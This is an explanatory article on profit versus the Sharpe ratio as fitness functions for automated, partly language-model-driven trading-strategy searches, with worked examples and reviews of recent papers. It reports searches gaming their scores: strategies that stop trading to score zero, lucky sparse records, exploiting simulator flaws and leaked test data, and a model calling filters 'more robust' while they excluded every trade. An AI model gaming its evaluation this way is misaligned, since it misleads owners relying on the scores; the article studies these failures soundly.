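# Choosing a fitness function for automated trading-strategy search: profit, the Sharpe ratio and how each can be gamed

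## What a fitness function does in a strategy search

A fitness function gives each candidate in an automated search a score, which the search uses to rank the candidates and decide which to keep. In finance the candidates are trading strategies, which are rules that turn market data into orders, such as "buy $5,000 of Bitcoin if the price has risen for ten minutes". Such a rule can be a short computer program, so another program can produce a thousand variants, test each on old prices and discard most of them. The usual fitness functions are profit or some ratio of profit to risk, and they can favour quite different strategies.

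Searches like this are older than language models. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) cites evolutionary searches for trading rules from 1997 and 1999. Newer systems use a language model to produce the variants. In *AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026), the model writes and rewrites strategies as Python code, so each change can reflect an idea about markets, whereas older programs mostly shuffled parts at random. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google and Cambridge in which the model first proposes a hypothesis about the market, then turns it into code.

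In each round of the search, a language model receives an existing strategy's source code and results and writes a changed version. A simulator then backtests that version by running it through past prices, working out which of its orders would have gone through, and recording what they gained or lost. The fitness function reduces this record to one number. If the number is high, the program stores the candidate and later gives it back to the model as a starting point for more changes. If it is low, the program usually doesn't build on the candidate.

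The score picks the final winner and also decides which code becomes the parent of the next attempt, so any bias in the score acts again in every generation. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, points out that an agent in such a loop performs dozens of backtests before its operator sees a single figure.

### The measures, on six months of made-up returns

If a strategy trades a $100,000 account for six months without enlarging its positions as profits come in, each month's return is that month's profit or loss divided by $100,000.

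| Month | Profit or loss | Return | Account value at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3,000 | +3% | $103,000 |
| 2 | −$1,000 | −1% | $102,000 |
| 3 | +$2,000 | +2% | $104,000 |
| 4 | −$4,000 | −4% | $100,000 |
| 5 | +$3,000 | +3% | $103,000 |
| 6 | +$3,000 | +3% | $106,000 |

PnL (profit and loss) is the money made or lost over a stated period, which is $6,000 in this example. The average return is 1% a month. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they scatter around that average. The six squared deviations add up to 42. Dividing this by five (one less than the number of months, the usual correction for a small sample) and taking the square root gives a volatility of 2.9% a month.

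The Sharpe ratio divides the one by the other, after taking off what the money could have earned without risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns × √(periods per year)

With a risk-free rate of 0.2% a month, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.8 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.28. Multiplying by √12 gives a yearly ratio of 0.96. The multiplier is a square root because, if the months are independent, average return grows in proportion to time while volatility grows with the square root of time. For daily data, stock traders use √252 because a year has about 252 trading days. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls the ratio the industry standard for risk-adjusted return. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, calls it the most widely used statistic for comparing trading strategies.

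The Sharpe ratio is not always computed the same way. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), a study of commodity funds, leaves out the risk-free rate, which would raise the made-up account's ratio from 0.96 to 1.20. The difference does no harm as long as every candidate in a search is scored the same way, but it is a good reason to check how two papers computed their Sharpe ratios before comparing them.

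A drawdown is a fall in account value from a peak to a later low, and the maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. In the example it is the $4,000 drop in month 4. The Calmar ratio is the annualised return divided by the maximum drawdown. A 6% return in half a year is 12% a year, and 12 ÷ 4 gives a Calmar ratio of 3.0. Li and colleagues measure the fall in cumulative return, which gives the 4% used here. *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading* (2026) instead divides the fall by the peak, which gives a drawdown of 3.85% and a ratio of 3.12.

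Doubling every position doubles PnL to $12,000. It also doubles volatility and drawdown, so the Calmar ratio stays at 3.0 and the Sharpe ratio (without the risk-free rate) stays at 1.20. A measure is scale-invariant if it does not change when the trader multiplies every position by the same constant and costs grow in proportion. William Sharpe derives this property in his lecture slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection* for positions that need no capital of their own, where the risk-free rate drops out.

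Costs do not always grow in proportion, though. Turnover is the amount a strategy trades relative to the size of the account. If the example account bought and sold $1 million worth of assets in the six months, its turnover was ten. Fees rise in proportion to turnover. At 0.1% of each trade, they would come to $1,000, and the $6,000 in the table would have been $7,000 before fees. Market impact, the price move against a trader caused by the trader's own orders, is harder to determine. For example, a large purchase can drive up the price of its own later portions. Historical prices don't include the effect of orders that were never sent, so a simulator has to add an estimated charge. PnL after fees and that charge is called impact-adjusted PnL.

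### Why the score is only a proxy

The owner of a strategy wants future profit at a tolerable risk, which nobody can measure in advance. The search instead uses a number that a simulator computes from past data. This number is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the goal and can diverge from it under optimisation. The first gap is between past and future. Sharpe notes in his slides that analysts use statistics from, say, the last 36 months to predict the same statistics for the next month. Kidd warns that we cannot assume the future will look much like the past.

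A strategy can also score better than another without earning more over the same period. Li and colleagues tested several systems on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese stocks, including QuantaAlpha, an earlier search system that also uses a language model. In one setting, the daily correlation between QuantaAlpha's forecasts and the actual returns averaged 0.031, compared with 0.006 for an ordinary neural network that used only a standard library of signals. After costs, however, the neural network beat the index by 0.5% a year, while QuantaAlpha fell short of it by 0.2%. That difference in returns may well be noise, but QuantaAlpha's fivefold lead in forecasting score led to no visible gain in profit.

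This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about British monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the law's popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If people select hard enough on a stand-in for what they want, they get more of whatever raises the stand-in, which may not be what they wanted.

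*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, borrows a list of four ways this can happen, two of which fit strategy search closely. The first, "regressional" Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the score and merit. A high backtest score is part merit and part luck, so picking the highest score selects for both. Through luck alone, the best of 1,000 independent strategies with no edge will show, on average, an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 after one year of daily data, according to a formula Pav uses for the expected maximum.

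"Extremal" Goodhart is a worse problem, in which the proxy works well over the ordinary range but optimisation pushes candidates outside it. Suppose a simulator fills every order in full at the quoted price. That is nearly accurate for a $1,000 order. But simulated profit grows with order size, so a search that ranks by profit will keep selecting larger orders until it reaches sizes that no real market would fill at that price. The score rises smoothly throughout, so it gives no sign of where it stopped reflecting achievable profit.

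How bad the outcome gets depends on how the proxy errs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with rare but enormous errors making the strong form more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, where the proxy gradually loses its information but the goal still reaches its maximum. Optimising a proxy can therefore be worthwhile despite Goodhart's law. As a basic check, the same paper suggests testing whether proxy and goal stay correlated as the proxy rises.

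In trading, the goal can't be observed directly, and the nearest substitute is data that the search has never used. Researchers therefore split the historical data into a validation period, which the search uses to score and select strategies, and a later test period, which they hold back until the search is over. This separation is easy to break, and if test data influences the search, the test score becomes just another validation score. Li and colleagues found that earlier language-model systems took feedback from the same period they used to report final results, and that the evaluation code these systems shared let test data leak into the feedback.

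### MadEvolve

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search in unusual detail and gives the reasons for its choice of fitness function. The system was first built to improve algorithms in cosmology. For trading, it uses the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of Bitcoin in US dollars for each minute, plus the volume. The price forecaster is fitted to data from 2022 and 2023. The search selects strategies on 2024 data, and the test period runs from 1 January to 10 October 2025.

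Once a minute, a strategy may place a single limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. The simulator counts a buy order as filled if the price in the next bar falls below the limit, and a sell order if the price rises above it. Each new order replaces the previous one. The language models can edit only a marked block of the strategy's code, which excludes the simulator and the profit accounting, so a candidate cannot raise its score by changing how it is scored.

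The researchers ran the search five times, with a different part of the code open to change each time.

| Run | What the search could change | Fitness function | Candidate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The position to aim for | Impact-adjusted PnL | 990 |
| 2 | The placing of orders | Impact-adjusted PnL | 997 |
| 3 | Both of these | Impact-adjusted PnL | 1,059 |
| 4 | The inputs to the price forecast | Forecast accuracy | 775 |
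| 5 | Forecast inputs and the whole strategy | Impact-adjusted PnL | 743 |

All five start from the same hand-written baseline. Its forecaster is a linear regression on three moving averages of recent one-minute returns, which react over about 1, 5 and 10 minutes. The strategy converts the forecast α into two target positions in dollars:

long target = (A ÷ σ) × (α − f)

short target = (A ÷ σ) × (α + f)

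Here σ is the typical size of a forecast, A is a sizing factor ($10,000 by default) and f is a threshold for fees. The strategy buys towards the long target if its position is below that target, sells towards the short target if its position is above that one, and otherwise does not trade. If the forecast exceeds the threshold by 2σ, for example, the long target is $20,000. A larger f widens the gap between the targets, so the strategy trades less often. The strategy then applies some further corrections and caps the position at $200,000 in either direction.

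On 2024 data, this baseline earned about $83,000 after fees and estimated impact, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.81. On the test period it earned $47,000, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.82. It traded $502 million in 2024, roughly seven times the position cap every day, so its profit was about 1.6 cents per $100 traded. The simulated exchange fee is 1.5 cents per $100, so an overlooked cost of about that size would have wiped out nearly the whole year's profit.

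Those Sharpe ratios are also suspiciously high. Pav does not expect a strategy's true annualised ratio, measured on daily returns, to go much above 2.5, and these ratios come from a three-input regression that nobody has optimised yet. The price data are likely part of the explanation, because they merge trades from several exchanges. Kvasiuk and colleagues blame artificial structure in the merged series for forecasts that look too accurate. They call the backtest "still far from being realistic" and do not expect the figures to carry over to a real exchange, so the dollar amounts are poor evidence of what anyone could earn. Comparisons between the baseline and its descendants are more informative because both are tested in the same simulator, though the search may have produced descendants that exploit the simulator's flaws better than the baseline does.

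For the four runs that evolve trading code, the researchers chose impact-adjusted PnL over the Sharpe ratio for two reasons. The Sharpe ratio "can be inflated by trading more selectively", which would steer the search towards strategies that trade too little. The PnL figure already includes a trading-cost penalty that "internalizes the risk-aversion role Sharpe typically plays", and it still rewards a strategy for making money at scale. The researchers concede that a search can raise profit by scaling positions up, and they rely on the estimated impact charge, which grows faster than trade size, to limit this.

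## How a Sharpe objective can reward trading less

Kvasiuk and colleagues' first argument against using the Sharpe ratio is that a strategy can raise it by acting only on its most confident forecasts or by not trading in noisy periods. The argument is largely arithmetic, so anyone can check it without market data. Skipping a trade usually lowers both average profit and volatility. If volatility falls by the larger proportion, the ratio rises even though the strategy earns less. A search that ranks strategies by this ratio then favours under-trading, which means passing up trades that would add to expected profit after costs.

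### Skipping weak signals

A small model shows how large this effect can be. It is a made-up example and comes from none of the papers.

Each day a strategy receives a signal s, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a $10,000 position, a signal of +1 predicts a $10 gain for a buyer, and a signal of −2 predicts a $20 gain for a short seller, who profits when the price falls. The signal is weak because ordinary price noise changes the position's value by about $200 a day. If |s| exceeds a threshold θ, the strategy takes a $10,000 position in the signal's direction and closes it at the end of the day. Otherwise it does not trade, and the day counts as zero profit.

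Let b be the $10 and σ the $200. Let φ(θ) be the height of the normal curve at θ, and Q(θ) the area under the curve beyond θ. Then, with a risk-free rate of zero:

share of days traded = 2Q(θ)

average daily profit = 2bφ(θ)

standard deviation ≈ σ√(2Q(θ))

daily Sharpe ratio ≈ (b ÷ σ) × 2φ(θ) ÷ √(2Q(θ))

The average profit is the integral of b|s|φ(s) over both tails of the curve. Since the integral of sφ(s) from θ upwards is φ(θ), the average profit is 2bφ(θ). The standard deviation depends only on the traded days, each of which contributes a variance of about σ², because idle days contribute none.

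Raising θ always lowers the average profit, since the normal curve gets lower away from its centre. The Sharpe ratio, however, rises at first. A trade on a signal of 0.1 earns $1 on average, yet it adds as much noise as a trade on a signal of 2. Dropping it therefore costs almost nothing and removes a full day's worth of variance. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the peak:

φ(θ) ÷ Q(θ) = 2θ

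The left side is the average size of the signals that the strategy still trades. The ratio therefore peaks when the smallest of these signals is half the average size, at θ = 0.61.

Now suppose each traded day costs $5, half the expected profit from a signal of 1. Profit is highest at θ = 0.5, where the weakest trade is expected to break even. The Sharpe ratio peaks at a higher threshold, θ = 1.02, where the weakest trade's expected profit after costs is half the average trade's.

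| Threshold θ | Days traded | Yearly profit, no costs | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Yearly profit, $5 cost | Sharpe ratio, $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $2,011 | 0.633 | $751 | 0.236 |
| 0.50 | 62% | $1,774 | 0.711 | $997 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 54% | $1,669 | 0.714 | $987 | 0.422 |
| 1.02 | 31% | $1,195 | 0.679 | $807 | 0.458 |
| 1.50 | 13% | $653 | 0.562 | $484 | 0.417 |

The ratios are annualised over 252 days. Without costs, the threshold with the highest Sharpe ratio raises the ratio by 13% compared with trading every day, but lowers profit by 17%. With costs, the most profitable strategy trades on 62% of days, while the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio trades on 31%. The latter's Sharpe ratio is 15% higher, but it earns 19% less. The strategy in the bottom row, with a threshold of 1.5, earns less than half of the achievable profit after costs and still has a higher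 Sharpe ratio than the most profitable strategy.

Including trading costs is right, but in this model it widens the difference between the trades selected by maximizing profit and those selected by maximizing the Sharpe ratio. With the $5 cost included, both methods drop trades that lose money on average, but maximizing the Sharpe ratio also drops many that would have made money after the cost.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumption of a fixed position size. Without costs, a strategy that sizes its position in proportion to the signal can trade every day and reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.794, higher than at any threshold in the table. With the $5 charge, now in proportion to position size, the Sharpe ratio is highest when the position is proportional to the signal's size minus 0.5, and zero for signals weaker than 0.5. This strategy has a ratio of 0.514 and trades on the same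 62% of days as a strategy selected for profit. When position size can vary, a Sharpe objective can therefore reward making a profitable trade smaller, but not skipping it.

So the argument is strongest for strategies whose positions are fixed or capped. MadEvolve's baseline is an intermediate case. Its target positions grow with the forecast above a fee threshold, which is close to the model's ideal, but a position cap and an order-size limit restrict that growth when forecasts are strong. The owner of a strategy that can't vary its position from day to day might still borrow to enlarge every remaining trade. This is the standard reply to the whole objection, but it holds only under certain conditions.

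This incentive can become much stronger if the backtester leaves out idle days when it computes the average and standard deviation but still multiplies by √252. At θ = 2, the strategy trades about 11 days a year and earns $272 before costs. Its correct Sharpe ratio is 0.40, but the faulty calculation gives 1.88. The faulty figure keeps rising as the threshold goes up, which would push a search towards strategies that almost never trade.

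### A handful of winning days

In the threshold model, the strategy's skill is real and the averages are exact. But a search tests strategies on only one stretch of history, in which a strategy that rarely trades may have done well by luck.

Take a strategy that makes the same profit on five days of a 252-day year and does nothing on the other 247. For k equal wins and no losses, the annualised Sharpe ratio works out as:

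√(k ÷ (1 − k ÷ 252))

This is close to the square root of k. Five wins give about 2.26, whether each win was $1 or $10,000. A strategy that bets the same amount every day and wins 55% of the time, with wins and losses of equal size, makes an average of 0.1 of a stake per day. Its standard deviation is 0.995, so its true annualised ratio is 1.6. It scores lower than the five wins, even though an edge like that over hundreds of bets is worth a lot more.

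Five coin flips all come up heads about once in 32 tries. If 100 candidates with no skill make five trades each, and their results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one has a perfect record. The genuine 55% strategy scores above 2.26 in only about one year in four. A search that keeps the highest score will therefore usually discard the skilled strategy and build on a lucky one.

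Luck also helps busy strategies, and picking the best of a thousand will produce an impressive ratio either way. But the standard deviation measures only the risks that have turned up so far, so a sparse record can hide a risk of large losses that a busy one would reveal. Suppose each trade wins $1 with 90% probability and loses $10 with 10% probability, for an average loss of ten cents. Over five trades, the strategy still has a 59% chance of winning every time and showing a Sharpe ratio of 2.26. Over 252 trades, it would suffer about 25 of the large losses and its ratio would be poor.

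A high Sharpe ratio is also easier to get by luck when a rule rarely trades. Suppose a rule has five winning days and three losing ones, all of the same size, for a ratio of 0.71. A language model adds a condition on trading volume that happens to exclude the three losing days, and the ratio rises to 2.26. Removing three losses from a record of 139 wins and 113 losses would raise it only from 1.65 to 1.85. A filter that fits a few chance events therefore raises the score far more in a small record, and a search can try hundreds of filters. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EVOQUANT*, warn that a system with many candidates can look impressive by exploiting low trade counts. Statistical corrections for the number of candidates can discount some of this luck.

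### No trades at all

A strategy that never trades has an average profit of zero and a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a study of sequential decisions, rules this case out by assuming that the variance is always positive. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) defines zero divided by zero as zero. A search program also has to return some number for such a strategy, and the programmer's choice of number can determine which candidates survive.

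fynance's *SharpeLoss*, a function for training trading models directly on the Sharpe ratio, adds 0.00000001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With the default risk-free rate of zero, an idle strategy scores 0. Set the rate to 2% a year without crediting interest on idle cash, and the same strategy scores about −7,900 before annualising, because a tiny shortfall is now divided by an even tinier number. The same division can work in a strategy's favour. With the rate at zero, a steady gain of 0.001% a day with no variation scores 1,000. A search could find a flaw in a simulator that produces such a record and take it for a brilliant strategy.

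A score of 0 for idleness beats every strategy that loses money, which early in a search may be most of them. Mao and colleagues, whose score relies largely on improvements in the Sharpe ratio, started with three Bitcoin strategies whose ratios on test data were −0.84, −1.12 and −1.54. After optimisation, the third still had a ratio of −1.05 and lost 9.7% a year. If idle cash earned the risk-free rate and the program scored zero variance as 0, deleting all of that strategy's trades would have improved its ratio more than the optimisation did.

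To prevent this, the system applies a separate rule before ranking candidates by score. It rejects any candidate that made fewer than a minimum number of trades in either the validation period or a later period, however good its ratios. This removes candidates that don't trade and those that did well on very few lucky trades. However, the search can still settle on strategies that barely meet the minimum, and a fixed count doesn't measure whether a strategy is skipping profitable trades.

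A profit objective can also reward not trading. In *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies with Vectorial Genetic Programming*, Menoita and Silva (2025) evolved trading rules for two US stocks and a Portuguese index. Their first fitness function was return on investment, which is net profit divided by the starting money. Some candidates stopped trading, because zero profit scores better than a loss. Menoita and Silva then gave inactive candidates the worst possible score.

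Sharma and Shroff's AlgoEvolve search produced idle strategies more than once. In preliminary trials, they gave it several objectives and used Pareto selection, which keeps any candidate that no other candidate beats on every objective. A strategy that never trades has no volatility and no drawdown, so nothing can beat it on risk, and it survives even if it earns nothing. They report "trivial zero-exposure optima", top-ranked strategies that held no positions.

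They switched to a single score that adds a measure of consistency across stocks to total return, but the problem came back in another form. In a run with fixed instructions to the language model, generations 5 to 12 made no trades on the validation stocks and returned 0.0%. The first generation's rule was to sell when the relative strength index, a 0-to-100 gauge of recent gains against recent losses, rose above 70. By generation 10, the rule required a reading above 75 and a price above its 20-bar average. The model's written reasoning described such additions as making the strategy more robust, but together they excluded every trade.

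The Sharpe ratio was not the fitness function in that run, so it can't be the cause. The model's habit of adding filters and its unchanged instructions are a likelier explanation. Still, a profit objective rewards not trading only when the alternative is losing money, so trading again improves the score as soon as the search finds one profitable trade. A Sharpe objective can reward making fewer trades even when all of them are profitable.

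### When a larger gain lowers the score

An unusually good day raises the standard deviation, much as an unusually bad one does, so an extra gain can lower the Sharpe ratio even if nothing else in the record changes.

*The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (Černý, 2020) gives the example of an investment that returns −1%, 1% or 2% with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1%, so its Sharpe ratio is 1. If the best outcome rises from 2% to 11% and the others stay the same, the mean rises to 4% but the standard deviation rises to 5%, so the ratio falls to 0.8. Everyone would prefer the second investment, because it is never worse than the first and sometimes much better.

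For returns with mean m and standard deviation s, a little calculus shows when this begins. Adding a small amount to one period's return lowers the ratio if that return is already above:

m + s² ÷ m

A strategy that makes an average of $100 a day with a standard deviation of $1,000 has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.59. Its cutoff is $10,100, ten standard deviations above the average. If one ordinary day's profit grows while the others stay the same, the ratio rises to about 1.88 when that day reaches roughly $10,100, then falls. If the day brings in $50,100, the year's profit nearly triples from $25,200 to $75,200, but the ratio drops to 1.44. As that day's profit grows further, the ratio approaches 1, which is also the ratio for a year with a single winning day and no other trades.

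An ordinary strategy rarely has a day ten standard deviations above its average, so for such a strategy this problem is rarer than the other two. It becomes common when the Sharpe ratio is very high, because the cutoff's distance above the mean is s divided by the daily ratio. MadEvolve's best validation ratio was 8.85. If that figure comes from daily returns and a 365-day year, the cutoff is only about two standard deviations above the average day. At that level, a search that ranked by Sharpe would reward strategies for cutting off some fairly ordinary good days.

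*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) shows that discarding profit can raise the Sharpe ratio. If a return is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, capping it at 1 lowers the mean by 40%, to 0.60. The standard deviation falls slightly more, to 0.58, so the ratio rises from 1 to 1.03. An automated search could raise its score in a similar way by adding a rule that closes winning positions early.

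Zhitlukhin's remedy is the monotone Sharpe ratio, defined as the highest ordinary Sharpe ratio that an investor could get by discarding some part of the return. A larger gain can never lower it, since the investor always has the option of discarding the extra. If a return X has a positive average and some chance of a loss, the monotone ratio S follows from a search over a single number c:

1 ÷ (1 + S²) = the smallest possible average of (1 − cX)², counting the square as zero whenever cX exceeds 1

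In Černý's example, the best choice is to ignore everything above 2%, which brings the ratio back to 1. But the new measure fails badly on sparse records because, as Zhitlukhin shows, it is infinite for any return that is sometimes positive and never negative. The strategy with five winning days and no losses would get an infinite score, so a search using the monotone ratio would need a minimum trade count even more than a search using the ordinary ratio.

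A similar effect applies to position sizes. Ferson and Siegel (2001), in *The Efficient Use of Conditioning Information in Portfolios*, studied portfolios that have the smallest variance for a given mean when the trader can use information such as a signal. For one asset that requires no capital, the problem has a short solution. If μ is the profit that the signal predicts per unit held and σ is the noise around it, the best position is proportional to:

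μ ÷ (μ² + σ²)

The position grows with the forecast until μ equals σ and then shrinks. A forecast of 3σ gets 60% of the position that a forecast of σ gets. The trader puts less money on the best opportunities because a full bet on them would make profits uneven, which counts as variance even if the profits are nearly certain. In the threshold model this would matter only once a signal reached 20 standard deviations, so it doesn't affect weak daily forecasts. It could affect a search if flaws in the simulator make some price moves look almost perfectly predictable.

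### How much of this appears in real searches

The two measures clearly conflict in one of Sharma and Shroff's results. Their main comparison includes the simpler version of AlgoEvolve, whose instructions stay fixed, and the full version, which also rewrites its own instructions. It also includes a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

| Method | Average daily return | Daily volatility | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
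|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoEvolve, fixed instructions | 0.10% | 0.29% | 5.71 | 0.42% |
| AlgoEvolve, evolved instructions | 0.31% | 0.88% | 5.60 | 1.59% |
| Random forest | 0.51% | 1.52% | 5.24 | 7.27% |

Ranking the versions by Sharpe ratio reverses their ranking by return. The fixed-instruction version had the highest Sharpe ratio, so someone choosing by that measure would have picked it, even though it spent eight generations not trading and earned a third as much per day as the full system.

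That would not necessarily be a mistake. If costs grew in proportion, tripling its positions would bring its return to about 0.31% a day and its volatility to about 0.87%, nearly identical to the full system's figures. The test periods also last only 20 to 30 trading days. Over 20 days, chance alone moves an annualised Sharpe ratio by about 3.5 in either direction, so a gap of 0.11 is too small to be meaningful. The table shows that the choice of measure can change which system wins, but the data are too limited to show which system was better.

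Mao and colleagues provide some evidence against the worry. Although their score is based mostly on the Sharpe ratio, yearly returns on test data rose for all seven of their strategies, by 4 to 20 percentage points. However, their system also gives some weight to returns and enforces the minimum number of trades, so this is not a pure Sharpe objective. Most of the strategies were also poor to begin with. Fixing a strategy that trades on bad signals will usually improve both profit and the Sharpe ratio, so the two objectives rarely conflict until the easy improvements run out.

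MadEvolve argues that a Sharpe objective would lead to under-trading but doesn't test this. All five of its runs maximised impact-adjusted PnL. Kvasiuk and colleagues also tuned the strategy's settings with Optuna, a program that searches for good parameter values, and ran a separate strategy search with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, both with the same objective. Without a Sharpe-optimised strategy for comparison, readers can't tell whether one would have traded less, or by how much.

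The paper does show that a profit objective can also produce selective strategies. The winner of Run 1 trades only when its signal clears a band that widens as its position grows and as its recent trading increases. Run 3's winner ignores forecasts below a threshold of at least 1.2 times the estimated fee, and halves its next order after heavy trading unless that order reduces risk. Optuna, starting from a baseline with no minimum trade size, chose a minimum of $751. The Claude Code search made its second big jump in profit after it found a rule that puts more money behind strong signals and trades less on weak ones.

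A strategy that passes up many trades may be avoiding those that cost more than they earn, which a good profit objective should encourage, rather than under-trading. Testing Kvasiuk and colleagues' claim would require repeating one of their runs with the Sharpe ratio as the fitness function, keeping the baseline and the number of candidates the same. One could then check whether the trades that only the profit-driven strategy made in the test period earned money after fees and market impact.

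## When a higher Sharpe ratio is still the better goal

A trader who gives up profit for a higher Sharpe ratio can often get the profit back by taking larger positions. This is the main argument for using the Sharpe ratio as a fitness function. The argument is correct when larger positions add almost no cost, and in that case a search that ranks by profit can keep the wrong strategies.

### Two strategies at the same volatility

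In a made-up example, two strategies each trade a $100,000 account. A busy strategy earns an average of $20,000 a year above the risk-free rate, with a volatility of $20,000. A selective strategy earns $12,000 with a volatility of $8,000. A search that ranks by profit keeps the busy one. But the owner could multiply the selective strategy's positions by 2.5, which would make it as volatile as the busy one.

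| Strategy | Average yearly profit | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | $20,000 | $20,000 | 1.0 |
| Selective | $12,000 | $8,000 | 1.5 |
| Selective, positions × 2.5 | $30,000 | $20,000 | 1.5 |
| Busy, positions × 0.4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 1.0 |

At the same volatility, the selective strategy earns 50% more. A cautious owner who wants a volatility of only $8,000 should also prefer it, because the busy strategy would earn just $8,000 at that level. If scaling is free, a strategy brought to any volatility V earns, on average:

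profit above the risk-free rate = Sharpe ratio × V

The strategy with the higher ratio therefore has the higher expected return at every level of risk. If yearly results follow a normal distribution, the busy strategy earns less than the risk-free rate in about one year in six, while the selective strategy does so in about one year in fifteen, whatever its size.

The economist James Tobin published the basis of this argument in 1958. If investors care only about average return and volatility, and can borrow and lend at the same rate, they can choose which mix of risky assets to hold separately from how much money to put into it. The best mix is the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, however much risk an investor will accept. A strategy-search program can therefore look for the highest ratio, and the owner can decide afterwards how much to invest.

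Leverage (holding positions larger than one's own money would pay for) also addresses much of the complaint about under-trading. In the threshold model, the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio after costs earned $807 a year, while the most profitable one earned $997. With positions 1.4 times as large, the first strategy would be as volatile as the second and earn about $1,140 a year.

An owner who runs several strategies has another reason to care about the ratio. If two strategies' results are uncorrelated, the best mix of them has a Sharpe ratio whose square is the sum of their squared ratios. The best mix of the busy and selective strategies would then have a ratio of √(1.0² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, and would earn about $36,000 a year at a volatility of $20,000. So a strategy that earns little on its own can still be valuable in a portfolio. The busy strategy is also worth keeping, but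 a search that saves only the strategy with the highest ratio would discard it.

### What makes extra size expensive

If the selective strategy already uses the whole account, multiplying its positions by 2.5 means borrowing $150,000. Interest at three percentage points above the risk-free rate adds $4,500 a year in costs and cuts the profit from $30,000 to $25,500. At 6.7 points, the strategy loses its advantage over the busy one. Futures traders largely avoid this problem because a futures contract requires only a deposit. But they may have to add to the deposit after a loss, and a trader who can't has to close positions at a bad time.

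Position limits can stop the selective strategy from matching the busy one's profit, which requires positions at least 1.67 times as large. If an exchange, a broker or the strategy's own code limits the increase to 1.5 times, the selective strategy earns only $18,000. A cap can also lower the Sharpe ratio. When a strategy that bets more on stronger forecasts is scaled up, its positions on the strongest forecasts reach the cap first, so most of the growth goes into weaker trades.

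The complaint that maximizing the Sharpe ratio leads to under-trading is fully valid when a strategy has too few good opportunities. Suppose the selective strategy makes 20 trades a year and already buys most of what other traders offer at a good price. Once its best trades are as large as the market allows, it can earn more only by adding weaker trades, which can lower the Sharpe ratio even when every one of them is profitable.

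Market impact usually sets in more gradually. Suppose the selective strategy's $12,000 is what remains of $15,000 after $3,000 of impact, and that the impact per dollar traded doubles when orders double. At 2.5 times the size, the strategy makes $37,500 before impact and loses half of that to impact, leaving $18,750, and its Sharpe ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.94. No other size would earn more, so under these assumptions it can't match the busy strategy's $20,000.

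Leverage also multiplies losses that the backtest never contained. If a trader runs a low-volatility strategy at ten times its original size, an unexpected 5% loss becomes a 50% loss.

### Experiments that trained on both objectives

Researchers have used both profit and the Sharpe ratio as objectives for decades, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) reviews 29 articles, nine of which use the Sharpe ratio or a version of it as the reward. Most of the others use some form of profit or return.

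The version in question is the differential Sharpe ratio, which John Moody and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An ordinary Sharpe ratio describes a whole record, but a program that learns while it trades needs feedback after every period. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a conference paper from 1998, keep two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns. After each new return R, a small weight η moves both averages towards the latest values:

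new A = A + η(R − A)

new B = B + η(R² − B)

The running Sharpe ratio is A ÷ √(B − A²). The differential Sharpe ratio D is the rate at which this ratio changes as η rises from zero, which works out as:

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] ÷ (B − A²)^(3/2)

D therefore measures how much the latest return improved or worsened the record. For a strategy with an average return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, a gain of 1% gets a reward of 0.91 and a loss of 1% gets −1.11. D shares the ordinary ratio's penalty on very large gains. The reward peaks at a return of 10.1% and falls to 0.15 for a gain of 20%.

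Moody and Saffell's test on the S&P 500 index of US stocks compared two learning methods, so it can't show which objective is better. Saffell (2005) compared the objectives directly in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, training one system to maximise profit and another to maximise the differential Sharpe ratio. Each divided its money among three artificial assets whose prices followed short-lived trends hidden in heavy noise. The systems had to stay fully invested and could not sell short. Saffell ran 100 trials, using ten price histories and ten random starting points for each, with trading costs of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%.

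As costs rose, the Sharpe-trained system ended with more money on average than the profit-trained one. Neither system could use leverage, so leverage can't explain the difference. The reason may be that a few large price moves dominate a noisy profit figure, while the Sharpe ratio gives them less weight and so makes learning steadier. Saffell also cites earlier work with Moody in which training on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than training on profit. These are old results from small systems on simulated prices, but they show that a Sharpe objective can sometimes find the more profitable strategy even without leverage.

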